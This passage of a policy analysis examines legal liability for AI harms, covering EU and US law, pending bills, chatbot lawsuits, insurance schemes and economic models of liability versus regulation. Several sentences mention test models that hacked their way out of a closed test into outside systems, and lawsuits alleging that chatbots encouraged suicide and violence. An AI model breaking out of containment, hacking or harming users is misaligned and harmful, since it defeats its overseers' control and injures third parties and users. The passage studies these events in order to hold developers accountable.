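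The directive requires the claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

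Companies can't contract out of this liability, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what they owe the victim. If two companies are liable, each can owe the full amount. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its software updates introduce, or that it fails to fix with a necessary security update.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim. If the $500 million in the earlier example consisted of lost profits at hacked companies, those companies could recover none of it under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures a consumer, but not if it loses the consumer's money.

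A company can also avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception could be large for AI, because researchers often can't explain or predict what a model does. It is smaller for models that run on the developer's own computers, because knowledge gained while the developer still controlled the model also counts. Member states may remove the exception for particular kinds of product.

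A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims depend on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Anyone whose claim the product rules do not cover, such as a business that has lost money, now has to rely on the differing laws of 27 countries.

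Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal on October 22, 2026, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the product rules give a manufacturer a defense if it has neither put the product on the market nor into service. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. Brando Benifei, another Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

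Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act is mainly a safety law. Its fines go to public authorities, and it gives injured people no right to compensation.

### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law, made by judges case by case. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. In an early test for chatbots, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death.

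*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI later settled, and that courts have rejected attempts by chatbot companies to use Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 suits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers. But a settlement leaves the hardest questions open, including how a family can prove that a conversation caused a suicide. Most viable tort claims settle, which is one reason the law develops slowly.

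By June 2026 more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI. On June 1 Florida became the first state to sue the company. The state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states coordinated their suits but filed them separately, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected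 children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

Private plaintiffs filed five suits against OpenAI in the same week. Four are from individuals who allege that its products harmed them, and the fifth is a proposed class action over children's data. The plaintiffs have not proved any of these allegations in court.

The states' approach avoids some of the problems of proof. A family has to show that a chatbot caused one person's death, but a state that alleges deception can focus on what the company knew and what it told customers, and usually doesn't have to prove how a particular victim was harmed. However, this works only against a company that has made misleading claims, so a developer that described its risks honestly and released the model anyway would be harder to hold liable.

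### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about it or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The developer would be strictly liable in the last case. Unlike the European directive, the bill covers purely financial harm. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not easily argue that it never designed the harmful behavior.

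The bill doesn't define a defect for the strict liability claim, which leaves important questions to the courts. Someone who alleges careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, but that requirement doesn't formally apply to the strict liability claim. In the earlier example, a court that read the requirement into the claim would clear the developer that had installed the monitoring, while another court might not.

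Deployers would mostly avoid liability under the bill. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was present and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place, which gives companies a reason to avoid buying AI from developers that may not be able to pay. The bill would also apply to suits over harm that happened before it became law. That would help earlier victims, but it can't change the precautions developers took before the harm happened.

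Representative Lori Trahan announced another proposal, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.

The July break-ins raised the narrower problem of how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in by itself. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets both prosecutors and victims bring cases, but Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind, and no court has decided the question. Cohen and colleagues think a company might be liable for recklessness if it turned off a capable model's safeguards and left it a path to the internet. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers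 in 1988 and did damage he had not directed.

But the provision they rely on still requires someone to enter a computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it was trying to keep its models inside a closed test. A prosecutor would therefore have to persuade a court that giving the models hacking tasks was enough to show intent.

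Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to remove this doubt. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage, and a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to a Taiwanese news article (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

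The developer's standard is close to ordinary negligence, which is a low bar for a crime. Like other negligence standards, it would give no compensation to victims of a developer with reasonable safeguards. At a Senate hearing on September 30, law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also said that existing tort law was flexible enough to support some claims. Most Republicans on the panel were more concerned about falling behind China.

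| Law or proposal | What the claimant must show, besides harm and causation | Covers purely financial loss? |
|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Lack of reasonable care | Rarely |
| EU product liability directive | A defect, which a court may presume | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Yes |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Conduct that would be a tort if a human did it; blameless user and modifiers | Depends on the tort |
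| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Hacking by an agent; no reasonable safeguards; developer knew or should have known of its ability | Yes, for losses from hacking |

### How much tort law can do

Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law useful but secondary, and would probably choose regulation by an agency if they had to pick one. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A government can tax carbon because it can measure emissions, even though it can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he thinks it is hard to measure how much risk a developer's decision adds, but easier to trace an injury afterward.

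Much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true. Victims can usually identify the chatbot they talked to. They are less likely to identify the model behind a cyberattack; two organizations, for example, overlooked Anthropic's models. Many tort claims would therefore depend on reporting duties imposed by regulation.

Weil's strongest argument is for strict liability over negligence. He observes that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts in negligence cases ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask equally narrow questions about AI, such as whether a developer used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

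The difference matters most for precautions nobody has invented yet. Suppose $500,000 of new research would cut the remaining risk in the earlier example from 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent, preventing $1 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would save that $1 million, so it would fund the research. Under negligence, it owes nothing once it has followed established practice, so the research would save it nothing. Regulation has the same weakness, since an agency can require only precautions it knows about.

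Liability also requires less agreement about risk than regulation does. Legislators who disagree widely about the chance of disaster could still support a law that makes developers pay for any harm that occurs. But each developer then acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose the true remaining risk is 0.4 percent and five developers put it at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 percent. Their estimates are right on average, but the two most optimistic developers expect damages of only $0.5 million and $1 million. Each would earn $1.5 million, so both release their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win. They would require basic precautions from every developer, whatever its estimate. Weil would require insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to judge the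 risk.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that cases can take years or decades and that judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide what reasonable care requires. Weil answers that a legislature can announce strict liability in advance, and that developers will respond to the expectation of paying long before any judgment. Strict liability also spares juries the question of reasonable care. These are good answers, but they imply that existing tort law is not enough. Weil proposes punitive damages to address a separate problem, harms too large for a developer to pay for.

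He accepts that liability can't solve every problem. Courts can't easily compensate a country for election interference. If Meta published a model, Chinese developers learned from it and OpenAI then hurried out something dangerous in response, no court would make Meta pay. US judgments may also be unenforceable abroad. He would use subsidies, treaties and some direct regulation for such problems. Van der Merwe and colleagues want liability to continue even under strong regulation. The practical disagreement is about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation.

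Weil also argues that no set of rules could guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, except a global ban on models above some level of capability. Strict liability could produce a more selective halt, since a developer would not release a model if it expected to pay more in damages than it would earn. But the developer would still make that decision using its own estimate of the risk, and supporters of a moratorium want to take the decision away from developers.

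### Whether AI needs its own liability law

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues that existing law is sufficient. A job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. He thinks special rules for AI discourage companies from adopting it, even where it would be fairer than people, and favor large companies that can afford lawyers and audits. He prefers Utah's approach, under which a company can't escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI.

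Liability that applies only to AI can discourage a company from switching to a more accurate system. Suppose a lender's staff wrongly reject 50 applicants a year and an AI tool would wrongly reject 30. If the lender owes $1,000 for each mistake made by AI and nothing for those made by staff, the tool would cost it $30,000 a year in damages, so it has a reason to keep the worse system. If the same rule applies to both, the staff's mistakes would cost $50,000 a year, and the lender has a reason to switch.

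But equal treatment can also require new law. An employer generally has to pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If an employee sends fraudulent emails to win business for the company, the victims can often sue the employer, but they may have nobody to sue if an AI agent does the same without anyone's knowledge. SB 358 would give them someone to sue, so the law would treat the two cases more equally.

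Weil adds that users who dislike an unsafe product can switch to a competitor, but strangers it harms have no such influence over the developer. He also answers the complaint about compliance costs by noting that strict liability requires only payment for harm, not audits or paperwork that vary by state. Lyons's objection is therefore stronger against laws like Colorado's, which prescribe how companies must manage AI, than against a rule that makes someone pay when an agent commits a tort.

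## Liability for harms larger than a developer can pay

Strict liability makes a developer bear the full cost of a harm only if the developer can pay it. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion releases a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $100 million, and victims bear at least $900 million of the expected harm.

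Suppose a $200 million safeguard would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50 million in expected liability, so a firm that cared only about money would leave it out. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm and still save the firm only $50 million.

However, the possibility of bankruptcy also slightly subsidizes precautions, because victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that this subsidy matters little when disaster is unlikely. In this example, it lowers the effective cost of the $200 million safeguard by at most $200,000.

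### Punitive damages for near misses

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil proposes that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have gone much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the risk of harms too large for the developer to pay for.

Suppose the flaw behind the $1 trillion risk also has a 5 percent chance of causing a small accident, in which the model does $10 million in damage before someone stops it. To make up the missing $900 million, punitive damages for the small accident would have to be $900 million ÷ 0.05, or $18 billion, which the firm can pay. If the safeguard halves the chance of both events, it now saves the firm about $500 million, so the firm buys it.

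The method works only if near misses are fairly common. The firm can't pay more than $100 billion for a near miss either, so a near miss must have at least a 0.9 percent chance of happening, nine times the chance of the catastrophe. The method would not work for a danger that gives no warning.

The obvious objection is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened and that experts disagree about. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and that they would have to estimate only the risk this developer should have seen in this system, not the chance that AI in general kills everyone. Weil also argues that individual awards need not be accurate, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This last point is a good answer if juries err in both directions, but not if they consistently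 dismiss dangers that have never materialized. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a formula that raises damages for each warning sign on a fixed list. Weil considers the formula arbitrary, partly because many of the signs are matters of degree.

A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil would therefore impose the heaviest damages for accidents that the developer could have prevented only by measures that also made a catastrophe less likely.

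American law is a bigger obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. The ratio in the example is 1,800 to 1, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above 9 to 1 would be acceptable. Ten years earlier it had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, and that reasoning helps Weil's case. But in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most potential victims of a catastrophe would not be part of the lawsuit. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the constitutional limits.

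### Compulsory insurance

If the law requires liability insurance, a developer pays for a possible disaster in advance, through its premiums. Weil suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require the developer to carry that much coverage. The developer could release the model if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford.

Insurance is limited mainly by how much cover a firm can buy. Weil says that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, and Trout thinks that even a company with several policies could not get more than about $20 billion. In the example, $20 billion of cover would raise the amount victims can collect from $100 billion to $120 billion. A fair premium would be $20 million. The safeguard would halve it, bringing the firm's total saving to $60 million, which is still less than the $200 million the safeguard costs. Insurance makes a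 much larger difference when the firm is small. If a start-up worth $1 billion causes $20 billion in harm, the same cover would raise the share of losses that victims can collect from 5 percent to 100 percent.

Critics of compulsory insurance worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Insurers can counter it by charging careless firms more, making them pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. But an insurer that can lose at most $20 billion has no financial reason to care whether the harm stops there or reaches $1 trillion. Trout answers that the risks of smaller and larger catastrophes are probably correlated, so work to prevent one should help prevent the other.

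### Shared liability among frontier firms

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Riskier firms would owe more, so each would have a reason to become safer. Friedman bases the idea on state funds that make insurance companies cover a failed insurer's debts.

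A pool of five firms worth $100 billion each could pay $500 billion, or half of the $1 trillion harm. The industry's expected liability for the first firm's model would rise from $100 million to $500 million, but $400 million of that would fall on the other four. The safeguard would still save the first firm only $50 million, but it would save the other four $200 million, so they could contribute $150 million toward it and still save $50 million. Friedman hopes the firms will agree with one another on safety measures, such as sharing safety research and accepting third-party audits. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt that competitors may cooperate in this way.

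This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the other four firms would pay everything they are worth. If the law limited each of those firms' contributions to 20 percent of its worth, the pool could pay only $180 billion. An AI catastrophe would also probably reduce the value of every AI company when the victims needed the money. If all five firms lost half their value, the pool would fall to $250 billion even without the 20 percent limit.

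Moral hazard is again the main objection, since a firm might take more risks if its competitors will pay. Friedman would make the others pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has, so that firm would lose as much as it does today. He admits that this could destroy a firm whose safety work the world needs, and suggests that the others' payments could instead be loans. He also argues that competitors who fear one another's recklessness will watch one another more closely. The scheme would have little effect if courts rarely find the responsible firm liable.

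### The nuclear power scheme

In the 1950s, US power companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. In response, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 directed claims to the plant's operator, required the operator to carry insurance, capped liability and provided government money on top of the insurance. For serious accidents, operators now give up most of their legal defenses, so their liability is close to strict. Insurers share the risk through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

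As of 2024, each US nuclear plant site had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the operators of all the country's reactors would cover the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further. The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

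*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar scheme for frontier AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The scheme would cover events that caused catastrophic losses or "easily could have", including some near misses.

The cap is the scheme's weak point because, at $15 billion, it would protect most of the firm's $100 billion and give the firm even less reason to be careful than it has without the scheme. Trout argues in his 2025 article that a high enough cap does little damage, because beyond some level of harm developers would take the same precautions anyway. In the example, the cap would have to be at least $400 billion before the safeguard saved its owner $200 million. Trout's other suggestion, that developers pay a fee for the risk the government takes on above the commercial limit, is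 more promising. A fair fee for the remaining $985 billion would be $985 million, and the safeguard would halve it.

| Remedy | Victims of the catastrophe could collect | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to the other four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| Punitive damages, with a 5% chance of a near miss | $100 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion of insurance | $120 billion | $120 million | $0 |
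| Pool of five firms | $500 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
| Pool, with the others paying at most 20% of their worth | $180 billion | $100 million | $80 million |
| $15 billion cap, shared equally by five firms | $15 billion, plus any state money | $3 million | $12 million |
| Same cap, with a fair fee for full state backing | $1 trillion | $988 million | $12 million |

Only punitive damages and the government fee make the firm face nearly all of the risk, and both require someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The pool does not require this estimate, but it leaves half the harm uncovered.

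### When insurers act as regulators

Insurers might also make developers safer in ways that don't depend on how much the policy pays. Trout, who works for the AI insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that this happens under two conditions. Firms must be taking too little care for reasons that affect insurers less, and insurers must do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

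He thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, but he was surprised to find that developers' inability to pay is not the main reason. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion bill, although many start-ups could not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks developers neglect catastrophic risks because they are racing for market share, competitors can copy their safety research, and founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer does not compete for that market share and makes money by avoiding bad risks.

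Frontier AI does less well on the second condition:

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Why | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Yes |
| Large potential payouts | Insurers can't afford to wait and learn from claims | Not yet, because policies limit or exclude catastrophes |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm pays better than legal maneuvering | Mostly not |
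| A specialized insurer, ideally owned by its customers | It has expertise and shares its customers' interest in safety | Not yet |
| Little competition among insurers | The insurer keeps the benefit of its safety research | Only if the law encourages it |
| Recognized dangers | Insurers can model a danger they know about | Partly |

Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry around $100 million of insurance for all sorts of AI accidents, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would buy the policies from their own subsidiaries. He would instead require only the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each for specified catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that no single developer owns.

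No such policy is on the market. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that coverage much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. An annual premium of 10 percent is enough to cover a loss of the full limit every ten years, so a developer with a 0.1 percent annual risk of such a loss would pay 100 times the expected loss. Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would return any surplus to them. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for joint safety research.

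Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a reckless one. Trout concedes that this would be difficult but notes that a government agency would have the same problem. An insurer could still charge more when a model is used more widely, which would discourage developers from releasing it too widely, and could refuse to cover anyone who lacks particular safeguards.

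### Evidence from nuclear, cyber and motor insurance

Nuclear insurers have priced risk well. Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers inspect plants and add surcharges for weaknesses, and their ratings correlate with those of the federal regulator. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data showed the insurers' estimate was closer. But nuclear plants also have a strict federal regulator, so it is hard to say how much of their safety record is due to insurance.

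Cyber insurers are also good at pricing overall. In 2017 two global attacks cost them about $3 billion, yet US insurers' claims came to only 32 percent of premiums that year, partly because their policies exclude or limit many catastrophes. Evidence that they make customers safer is mixed. Some require basic protections such as a second login step, but Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers also hire lawyers who help keep damaging information about a breach secret. This reduces liability but makes it harder to learn from the breach.

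Motor insurance provides better evidence that insurers can reduce harm. Insurers paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. A recent US study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, although they were already safer than average. But the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths, which is consistent with moral hazard.

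The closest evidence on firms that can't pay comes from oil and gas. A study by Judson Boomhower, which Trout cites, found that when Texas made producers post bonds against environmental damage, small firms with poor records left the industry and pollution fell. The rule worked partly by driving out firms that could not afford to be responsible for their wells. A strict mandate for AI might also drive out small developers.

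### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most existing insurance cover for AI is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, which gives insurers a reason to add exclusions.

In January 2026, the organization that writes standard US policy wording introduced a generative AI exclusion for general business liability, according to the law firm Fenwick. The broadest of its three versions removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for almost any use or development of AI in policies for professionals and company directors. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for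 Generative AI Exposures* quotes a prediction that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the standard exclusions immediately. In July, however, a drafter of the exclusions still did not know how many had, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies, Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

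New insurance products cover only a small part of the gap. The website Agent Insured counted at least twelve insurers or programs selling substantial AI liability cover in April 2026. Testudo offered up to $9.25 million per risk and Armilla up to $25 million. Customers with good records of how they manage AI could combine policies from several insurers to get $50 million or more in cover. Fifty million dollars is 5 percent of the $1 billion in damage that US bills use as a threshold for catastrophic risk.

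Insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's filing also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They want insurers to ask about a customer's safeguards and staff training, check audits against recognized standards, and require performance tests and simulated attacks. Past claims are a poor substitute for these checks because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers also need to know which model each customer uses. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent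 of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

A large loss could make insurers withdraw entirely. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and the cost of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if a similar withdrawal made a slowdown worse. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policies that use insurance to speed up AI adoption. A legislator who wants insurers to restrain developers would design the market differently, because insurers can restrain developers only if they sometimes refuse to cover them.

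### Harms that no payment can reach

No court could award damages after human extinction or the collapse of the legal system. Smaller disasters can also kill the people who would have claimed damages. US damages for a death mostly compensate surviving relatives and don't count what the victim's life was worth to the victim, so a developer could owe little for killing a whole family.

Weil gives the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. Even without counting future generations, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, or $80 billion at the roughly $10 million per life that US regulators use. For a company worth $100 billion, punitive damages could cover that expected loss only if a near miss had at least an 80 percent chance of happening before the catastrophe.

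A government could instead tax a model's risk before release. But as Weil points out, officials able to measure that risk accurately enough to tax it could simply decide whether to allow the release.

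## Combining testing rules with liability

Governments can require developers to test AI systems before release and also make them pay for harm afterward. They already use both approaches for cars, drugs and factories. A legislator who combines them for AI has to decide how much to rely on each, and whether passing the tests should reduce a developer's liability.

### Shavell's four considerations

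Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard way of comparing safety rules with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, how likely the victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm knows more than the regulator. Developers usually know most about their own models, but governments know more about weapons. Before release, nobody knows much about what a new frontier model will do. Liability works badly when the firm can't pay or when victims can't tell who harmed them.

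Liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator also has to check careful firms. Suppose 1,000 employers use AI to screen job applicants. Reviewing every system at $50,000 each would cost $50 million. If five employers are sued and each lawsuit costs $1 million, liability costs $5 million. This advantage shrinks for frontier models, because a regulator has only a handful of developers to check.

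| Consideration | Catastrophe caused by a frontier model | Death after a missed sepsis warning | Biased screening of job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Favors neither clearly | Favors liability: the maker and the hospital know most | Favors liability: the vendor and the employer know most |
| Ability to pay | Favors regulation | Favors liability, if the maker has insurance | Favors liability |
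| Likelihood of a lawsuit | Favors regulation: misuse is hard to trace | Favors regulation: the death looks like any other from sepsis | Favors regulation: applicants rarely learn why they lost |
| Cost of running the system | Favors neither clearly: few developers to check | Favors neither clearly: one test can serve many hospitals | Favors liability: many employers to check |

The case for regulation is strongest for catastrophes. For AI tools that screen job applicants, an inexpensive rule, such as requiring employers to tell applicants when AI rejected them, could remove the main weakness of liability.

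In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) explains why neither liability nor regulation works well alone. The regulator doesn't know how risky each firm is, so its rules don't suit every firm. Liability doesn't make firms careful enough, because some avoid paying for the harm they cause.

Suppose one developer's model is low-risk and another's is high-risk, but the regulator can't tell which is which. A basic safeguard costs $2 million and an advanced one costs $5 million. Each safeguard would prevent $3 million of expected harm at the low-risk developer and $9 million at the high-risk one. Victims recover 60 percent of their losses on average, so each safeguard saves the low-risk developer $1.8 million in expected damages and the high-risk developer $5.4 million.

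| Policy | Low-risk developer installs | High-risk developer installs | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Neither | Both | $11 million |
| Basic safeguard required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $8 million |
| Both safeguards required, no liability | Both | Both | $10 million |
| Basic safeguard required, plus liability | Basic | Both | $12 million |

The regulator should require both safeguards if there is no liability, but only the basic one if there is, because the high-risk developer will then add the other without being required to.

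### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

That example assumes that each developer knows how risky its own model is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers who are too optimistic. In their economic model, one developer has already built an AI system and can sell it in two periods, the short run and the long run. Users gain from it, but it may harm everyone else, and the harm grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm will be, but the developer expects less than society does, and the regulator can't observe how much less. In the first period the developer can release the system to everyone or try it on a limited group. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period the developer can withdraw it, which ends the harm.

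Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm an activity causes outsiders. If the developer pays after the harm occurs, the tax works like strict liability. It leads to the right decisions when the developer and society agree about the risk, but an overly optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases its systems too readily.

A tax on expected harm can solve only part of this problem. Because the regulator calculates the tax from its own estimate and collects it in advance, it can produce the right decision about the final release, but not the right trial. An optimistic developer expects the trial to end in a profitable release, so it values the trial too highly and exposes too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge higher rates to more optimistic developers, but then any developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A uniform rate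 would be wrong for most developers.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a policy with two stages. If the expected benefits of immediate release exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows it. Otherwise the regulator permits only a trial, with a limit on the number of users, and then uses the results to approve full release or order withdrawal. It can set the limit from its own estimate of the risk, without knowing what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a trial at least that large. The best limit is

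trial users = K × (a × R × N ÷ K)^(1 ÷ (1 − a))

up to a maximum of K. N is the population and K is the number of users that would make the trial certain to be informative. The number a, between 0 and 1, is lower when small trials reveal more. R is the expected later gain per person from an informed decision, divided by the expected net loss today from each trial user. If N is 100 million, K is 10 million, a is 0.5 and R is 0.05, the limit is 625,000 users, and the trial has a 25 percent chance of being informative. A developer whose optimism doubled R would choose 2.5 million users.

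The policy doesn't rely on the developer paying for the harm, so it still works if the developer can't pay. But Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by the regulator's beliefs, so they assume those beliefs are correct. An overly fearful regulator would keep useful systems off the market.

In an earlier version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommended mandatory trials plus liability, without requiring the regulator's approval. That version's model assumed that everyone agreed about the risk. The developer also chose how novel its system would be, and more novel systems carried more uncertainty. Approval alone was not enough, because the developer still built systems that were too risky. Liability alone worked only if the developer could pay for all the harm. Combining mandatory trials with liability came close to the best result, even if the developer never had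 to pay more than its revenue. By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had replaced this combination with the two-stage policy.

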